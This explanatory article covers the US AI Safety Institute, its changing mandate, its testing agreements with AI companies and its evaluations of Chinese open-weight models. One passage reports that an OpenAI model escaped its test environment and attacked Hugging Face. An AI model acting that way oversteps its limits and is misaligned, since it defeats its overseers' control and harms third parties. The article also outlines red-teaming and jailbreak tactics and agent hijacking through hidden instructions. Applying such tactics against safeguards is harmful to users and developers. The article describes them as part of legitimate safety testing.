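# The US AI Safety Institute and international coordination among national AI safety institutes

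## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or something close to it. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Without such bodies, governments would depend largely on AI companies' own accounts of what their models can do. The institutes have reason to work together because a model released in one country is often in use in many others the same day.

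*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with model testing central to all three. The research is mostly on how to measure what a model can do, because the field is young and has few settled methods. An institute can use the methods it develops to write guidelines for companies, and it can share its methods and findings with developers, other agencies and foreign governments. It also advises its own government. In November 2026, for example, the British institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

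A national AI safety institute usually has a narrow remit. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose official description of it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, emphasizes "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British institute also tests whether models could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. Other parts of government mostly handle issues such as bias in hiring software, and some critics think the institutes neglect these questions.

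An AI safety institute typically lacks a regulator's powers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) offers a comparison with the American road safety agency, which crashes vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute can test models, but it cannot turn the results into binding rules, and it needs a company's agreement to get access to its models. The British institute, for example, has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

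Whether this is a weakness is disputed. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in it because a body without regulatory powers can stay small, hire specialists and avoid some political fights. They also thought that companies cooperated partly because refusal might bring tougher enforcement. If so, voluntary testing becomes less reliable where legislation becomes less likely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing two years later, no longer think the companies' goodwill is certain.

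An institute is harder to distinguish from a standards body. A standards body writes specifications that companies may choose to follow, usually after long consultation with industry, and it need not examine any particular product. An institute examines particular models and can supply the measurements that a standard is based on. The American institute does some of both, because it is part of a standards agency and is charged with helping industry write voluntary standards. Araujo and colleagues record a complaint that institutes duplicate what standards bodies already do.

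Private evaluators resemble the institutes most closely in their daily work. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research were building tests of dangerous capabilities before any government institute existed, and institutes have hired from the same small pool of experts. A government institute adds official standing, which probably helps in negotiating access to models, and a way to get sensitive information from other parts of government. Such information matters when testing, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the people who know what a dangerous answer looks like may not be free to tell a nonprofit.

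### How an institute tests a model

Most of the testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 used "frontier" for "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and for narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Because a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026, an institute needs continued access to new models to stay useful.

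A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix the problems testers find. Testers examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures to keep a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding filters that block dangerous answers. Testers check these safeguards by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker. They rephrase a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking parts or disguise it as fiction, and record which tricks get through. A trick that works is called a jailbreak.

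A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or because the tester gave poor instructions, allowed too few attempts or withheld a tool that a real user would have. Capability elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give, through better instructions, software tools and repeated attempts. A test that skips this step can make a dangerous model look harmless. Even after elicitation, a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because someone else may later find a better way to prompt the model.

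In a simple test of hacking skill, testers build an isolated computer network with a known weakness and hide a short string of text behind it. They give the model a command line, tell it to find the string, and leave it to work. If it returns the right string, it has broken in, so no human judge needs to interpret the result. The testers repeat the test with harder networks and compare success rates between models.

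The British institute grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them. According to institute figures reported by DIGIT, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, of a kind that can require ten years' experience. In a more recent comparison by the AI Security Institute, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Because anyone can download an open-weight model's files, the gap gives governments a rough idea of how long a hacking ability stays behind a company's safeguards before it is freely available.

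Comparisons like these depend on testers using the same methods. The British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use it.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The model for national AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with £100 million in funding, and in November, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to test new types of AI, do fundamental research on safety and make the work available to the world. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that summit participants agreed on an ambition to invest in public testing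 capacity, test models before and after release, and share results with other countries "where relevant". Much of the later cooperation between institutes goes back to this qualified promise to share results.

The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. That month the European Union opened its AI Office, and Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar.

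Later counts are higher. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a figure of ten countries besides Britain, but their linked source is the British announcement of the Seoul agreement, which Germany and Italy signed without having an institute. The figure therefore measures political support better than it measures testing capacity.

### Borderline cases

The EU AI Office fits the usual description of an institute least well. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, but it also enforces the legally binding AI Act. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, lists regulation first among the Office's functions and research and development first among those of the British and American institutes. A definition that required institutes to lack regulatory power would exclude the Office. It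 seems better to define an institute by its technical work and treat the lack of regulatory power as common but not essential. The AI Office is then a regulator that also does an institute's work, and its counterparts deal with it on testing knowing that it can also act against a company.

Japan's institute has the name, the official status and a place in the founding group, but the Japanese government has announced that the institute will not conduct research and development. Its tasks are to survey the field, examine evaluation methods and help create standards, and it planned to adopt tests that other institutes had developed. Araujo and colleagues still count it as a full member of the first wave. That is defensible, since someone has to turn experimental tests into procedures that ordinary companies can follow, but it means that an institute can belong to the group without being able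 to test an unreleased frontier model.

Some countries joined the international network with less than that. Australia was a founding member in November 2024, a year before its government announced an institute of its own, and Kenya also joined without one. By the spring of 2024 Canada had promised money for an institute, but by that autumn it had published almost nothing about it. These governments joined partly to learn from the better-equipped institutes.

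China has no single body that matches the definition. A Chinese AI Safety Network appeared in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether its members would have done the listed projects without it. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the institutes. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it is a coalition of existing organisations, not a government testing office with its own staff and mandate.

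### Staff, money and legal powers

The British institute is by far the better equipped of the two that work closest to the frontier. DSIT (2026), the science ministry that then housed the institute, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. When the Burnham government abolished DSIT in July 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

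ABC News puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American. The figures differ because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the $10 million that Congress provides each year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* shows that the congressional funding was unchanged over three fiscal years.

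| Body | Where it sits | Staff and money | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Over 100 technical staff (DSIT); about £66m a year (Mint) | Cannot compel access to models |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Less than a third of the British staff (Transformer); $10m a year from Congress (FedScoop) | Works through voluntary agreements |
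| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | €46.5m to set up, as of 2024 (Araujo and colleagues) | Enforces the AI Act |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Funding unclear in 2024 (Araujo and colleagues) | No regulatory powers |

### Why the American institute has a special position

On staff and money alone, the American institute would be a minor member of the group. It is important because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies or parts of one, and even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American parent. Any institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission, as both the British and the American institutes did with GLM-5.2. But outsiders can test a closed model before its release only if the company gives them access, and the US government has more influence over the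 American developers than any other government does.

The US government as a whole has that influence, and its institute has only a small part of it. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the institute was only peripherally involved, even though it is part of the same department. In September a White House request to the companies led to a 17-day break in British access to new models.

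The United States therefore has jurisdiction over the developers, while Britain has the testing capacity. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from the American one.

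## The American institute: its mandate, powers and independence

The American institute has changed its name twice, but its formal tasks have changed in substance only once, in June 2025. Most of the upheaval of 2026 did not involve its mandate. Between April and July the institute lost two directors, President Trump gave the security agencies the main role in testing new models for hacking ability, and White House officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models.

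### The mandate under three names

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute followed in November. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, lists three goals for the institute: advancing the science of AI safety by testing and red-teaming models, spreading good practice through guidelines and tools, and helping the parties involved coordinate. The institute set up a consortium for this last purpose in February 2024, with over 200 members from industry, universities, advocacy groups and government.

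Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute remained, but it did not take part in that winter's AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of a press release under which the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international work. The name announced in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped the word "safety".

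Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had told an awards ceremony a few days earlier that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it". The institute had never regulated anything and had no power to do so. MacKenzie welcomed the announcement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

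MacKenzie was right about the testing. The tasks that concern other countries are another matter.

| Subject | 2023 goals (Longterm Wiki) | Tasks since June 2025 (Department of Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Model testing and red-teaming, to advance safety science | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical |
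| Guidelines and standards | Safety practices, guidelines and tools | Guidelines on security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Rival countries' systems | Not among the three goals | Assess their abilities, their adoption and their weaknesses, including possible backdoors |
| Foreign rules and standards | Not among the three goals | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; ensure US dominance of international standards |
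| Partners | Companies, researchers and advocacy groups | Industry's main contact in government; joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the institute's third name. The mandate NIST now publishes replaces "AI" with "SI" and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff", but the six tasks are otherwise nearly word for word the same as in the 2025 text.

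Under the testing clause, the institute leads "unclassified" evaluations, so a classified testing programme needs a different leader, and it got one in June 2026. The clause also has the institute concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which in 2025 seemed to exclude the risk of a model escaping human control. That has been less clear since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this a "loss of control" and argued that it made the institute's mission more urgent, according to FedScoop.

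The international clause puts the institute in an odd position, because its staff are supposed to develop test methods with their foreign counterparts while also guarding against regulation by those counterparts' governments. This conflict hardly arises with the British institute, but the EU AI Office is also a regulator, so the American staff have instructions to resist part of its work. Cooperation on measurement can still suit both the institute and the EU office, because companies have less to complain about when they face one agreed test instead of two.

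### What it cannot do, and the bill to put it into law

The institute cannot license a model or delay its release, and like its British counterpart it cannot demand access to one. It also cannot use the government's stronger tools, such as export controls.

The institute also has no statute of its own. The commerce secretary sets its tasks, and a later secretary could rewrite them, as Lutnick did, without asking Congress. This flexibility may have helped the institute survive the change of president, since the new administration could change its name and purpose instead of closing it. But it also means that neither the institute's staff nor its foreign partners can be sure what it will be in two years.

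Obernolte's bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the institute into law. The House science committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026, and it had gone no further when FedScoop reported on it in late July. The bill provides $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because no one could yet know exactly what the institute would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at a hearing that the institute needs more resources. People who can test advanced models can earn far more in private companies, so he hopes to attract them for limited "tours of duty".

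Other proposals include compulsory testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions H.R. 6356, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes security testing of frontier models.

FedScoop reports a budget of $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2026, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave the same annual figure in November. The $55 million that some reports give for 2026 is therefore probably not the institute's own budget.

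### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The administration's work on AI security had become more urgent after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The final order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft reportedly gave it 90 (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

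Much of the order is about protecting government networks and coordinating the repair of software flaws. Section 3, on testing, tells the security agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks for a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

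The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release. A company that gives its partners access long before the public would therefore have to involve the government even earlier.

All of this is voluntary, and Section 3 expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. It also warns that sensitive details of the most capable models, once gathered in federal systems, would be a target for attackers.

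The order does not mention the institute. The Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work on section 3. They must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, on the overall process. But the NSA director must consult a shorter list of officials before designating a model, and that list does not include NIST. It includes the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy.

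Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the intelligence agencies more work. It directs the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence, and the defence and energy secretaries to help companies secure their data centres and most advanced technology. The memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

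Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more about offensive hacking than a civilian standards agency can, and because publishing a benchmark of that kind might help attackers. But some administration officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. Since these centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, Liu thinks the extra time and cost would be manageable. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which are not currently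 public.

The new process also covers only hacking. The order creates no similar process for biological or chemical weapons, so the government still seems to depend largely on the institute's voluntary tests in those areas.

### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it privately with leading AI companies. The scheme was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place.

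Public information about which models the White House guidelines cover comes from unnamed people familiar with them. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the guidelines apply only to closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. The definition is loose enough that a company and the White House could disagree about whether a particular model is covered.

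Open-weight models were exempt, whether American or Chinese. The likely motive was to help American developers compete with China, according to the AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted compulsory reviews of both kinds. The exemption matters less for Chinese models, because American officials can download them after release and had little prospect of seeing them earlier anyway. It is harder to defend for American models, because a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore more useful for these models than for closed ones, which their developers can still change or withdraw.

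On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the scheme. The text was still secret in September, so the public could not check whether these models had been included.

The scheme seems to influence companies even though it has no legal force. OpenAI held back its latest models while officials finished the framework, and industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

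Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends the informality, arguing that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, thinks the deeper problem is the lack of a predictable process set down in law, and that the present scheme concentrates the uncertainty on a handful of companies. Cairncross has a point about technical thresholds, which age quickly, but a statute could leave those to officials and still settle who does the testing, how long it takes and what the public learns. Secrecy also makes the reviews less useful abroad, because a foreign government that hears a model has passed through the American process cannot tell what the testers looked for or found.

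### The directors of 2026

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became head of CAISI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. The Journal reported that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Earlier that year the government had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

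His successor, Chris Fall, took over the same month and resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised a new director in the coming weeks. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would be acting director until then. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had joined NIST only in June. In November the Associated Press found that he was still doing both jobs and that the institute had lost other staff.

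Fall left at a bad time, twelve days before the framework was due and the day before OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who also has to run the rest of NIST, including its physics laboratories and manufacturing programmes, can hardly give the institute full attention.

### Whether the institute stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The institute kept testing models for use within government. White House officials had also made it take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the institute "has stopped publishing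 its research".

That wording is too broad. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the model came out on 16 June, and NIST lists the assessment among the institute's news. The institute has also continued to issue guidance. NIST's list of recent AI work includes practices, published under the CAISSI name, for handling incidents during model training and testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift here is how much better people do at a task, such as planning an attack, with a model's help than without it.

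Some items on NIST's list do not contradict the reports of a halt. The institute evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April, before the instruction. The November document in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) came from the agency's cybersecurity programme, which has its own staff and publications.

The reports and the list are compatible if the halt applied mainly to assessments of American companies' models. The Journal described an instruction about model assessments, which would leave the institute free to publish guidance on methods. The one assessment that clearly came later is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so publishing it revealed no American company's secrets and fitted the mandate to examine rivals' systems. No official has confirmed this explanation, and officials may instead have made an exception for GLM-5.2.

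If it is right, the public has lost the more valuable kind of report, because other institutes and private researchers can test GLM-5.2 themselves but not an unreleased American model. For that, they depend on what its developer, or a government with access, decides to publish.

### Closer to the White House

White House officials were involved in running the institute before the June order. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him in about April, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials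 told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

By then there was another body to coordinate with, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. It is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and to handle relations with AI companies, consumers and others, according to International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the administration's "AI czar", leads the Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among the four. The institute formally belongs to NIST, but some of its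 senior people answer or will soon answer to two White House officials, the NSA decides which models the new testing scheme covers, and a fourth group coordinates policy. It is not obvious who would settle a disagreement between them about a dangerous model.

Critics see a loss of independence, and told the Associated Press that the White House might tone down or alter findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries more about secrecy. In his view, the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, which draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others think being closer to the president could give a small, poorly funded office more influence, and perhaps more money.

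The hopeful reading has some support. The institute seems to have had little influence in its old position, since it played only a minor part in the export controls on Anthropic's models. Kratsios, one of its new supervisors, has told Congress that the institute needs more resources. It could never have been completely independent anyway, because it relies on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI has called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, perhaps out of respect for its technical work, but perhaps also because a voluntary tester suits the company better than the alternatives.

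The evidence so far favours the critics, though not on every point. There is no public sign that the White House has altered a finding. But Cairncross, the other new supervisor, was among the officials who ordered the halt in publishing, which keeps any embarrassing findings from the public without altering them. By November, the institute had neither the extra money nor a permanent director. A larger budget or a return to publishing assessments of American models would be good evidence for the hopeful reading. A higher rank within the administration would be weaker evidence, since the institute's findings could then reach the president without anyone else seeing them.

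## Agreements between the American institute and AI companies

Most of what the American institute knows about unreleased models comes from access agreements, under which companies voluntarily let it test them. By May 2026 it had announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the institute, in August 2024. Under each memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intended cooperation, the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute and the companies would also jointly study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety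 improvements to both companies.

The institute later renegotiated both memoranda. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It attributed the renegotiation to the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. Neither this announcement nor the one from 2024 includes the text of an agreement. NIST's focus shifted from safety risks in general in 2024 to mostly national security in 2026. In 2026 it also added "the state of international AI competition" to the things the government wanted to understand, and did not mention Britain.

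Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer was taking part after the May agreements. That count leaves out Meta, which NIST did not name in either announcement. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the Commerce Department took down the May announcement within a week, but there is no sign that the agreements ended.

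### How a test works under an agreement

An agreement covers a company's future models in general, so the two sides presumably settle the timing and details of each test separately. The company then gives the institute access to the model, which it can do without handing over the model's files. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, the institute's staff used cloud services to access the OpenAI and Anthropic models they used for comparison.

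Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can't tell whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try. But a model can have several layers of safeguards. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, the American models ran without system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, but kept the refusals they had learned in training, so the tests may still have understated what those models could do.

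Specialists from other agencies can join the institute's staff for the testing. They bring expertise that is scarce at a standards agency. Weapons laboratories, for example, have many people who can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. Many of the contacts go through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests, assess risks and conduct red-teaming on subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military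 uses.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use material they could not put on an ordinary network. Because the institute's mandate is unclassified, other agencies probably run much of this work.

After a test, the company gets feedback, which it is free to ignore, and other agencies can learn the findings through the taskforce, but the findings may never be made public. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not explain what counts as one evaluation, so several may concern the same model. But NIST lists only a handful of reports on particular models among the institute's news, which suggests that most of the evaluations were never made public.

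It is also unclear what happens if one side stops cooperating, because NIST's announcements mention no notice period, penalty or rule about findings the institute already has. Under a memorandum like those of 2024, a company could probably decline to provide its next model, and the institute would have no legal remedy. If the institute stopped testing, the company could continue releasing models.

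### What is public about the legal form

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding. The best public evidence about the renegotiated memoranda is a spokesperson's remark, quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST calls the arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "agreements", but they may also be memoranda. Some of their clauses, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding even if the rest are not.

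NIST is more specific about its agreements with some other partners. NIST's *Announcement* of joint work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computing between organisations, describes the agreement as a collaborative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that federal laboratories use for joint research. The project concerns ways to test models while protecting private information. If it works, the institute might be able to test a company's model without seeing the model's inner workings or showing the company its questions.

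Some companies provide tests instead of models. Scale, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published DualChem in October 2026. This benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is meant to help agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry. It was the first from Scale's partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

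### Testing Chinese models without permission

The institute's most detailed public reports are on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, covers nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The main comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

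To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the scoring of human exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, weighting the five subjects equally, and then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. On this scale, GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.4 mini got 749. GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times out of ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

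CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train a model on unpublished questions, and CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

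The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, followed in July. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This roughly matches the British institute's estimate of a four- to seven-month gap in hacking ability. The scores below are percentages from CAISI's assessment.

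| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21 | no score | 41 | 38 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 71 | 48 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 61 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 87 | 90 |
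| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 | 96 | 91 | 93 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 97 | 98 |

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a published jailbreak. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. None of the 31 published attacks succeeded, though the model was less resistant than the American models to attacks that CAISI developed specially. All these results understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because a person who runs their own copy can remove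 its refusals altogether.

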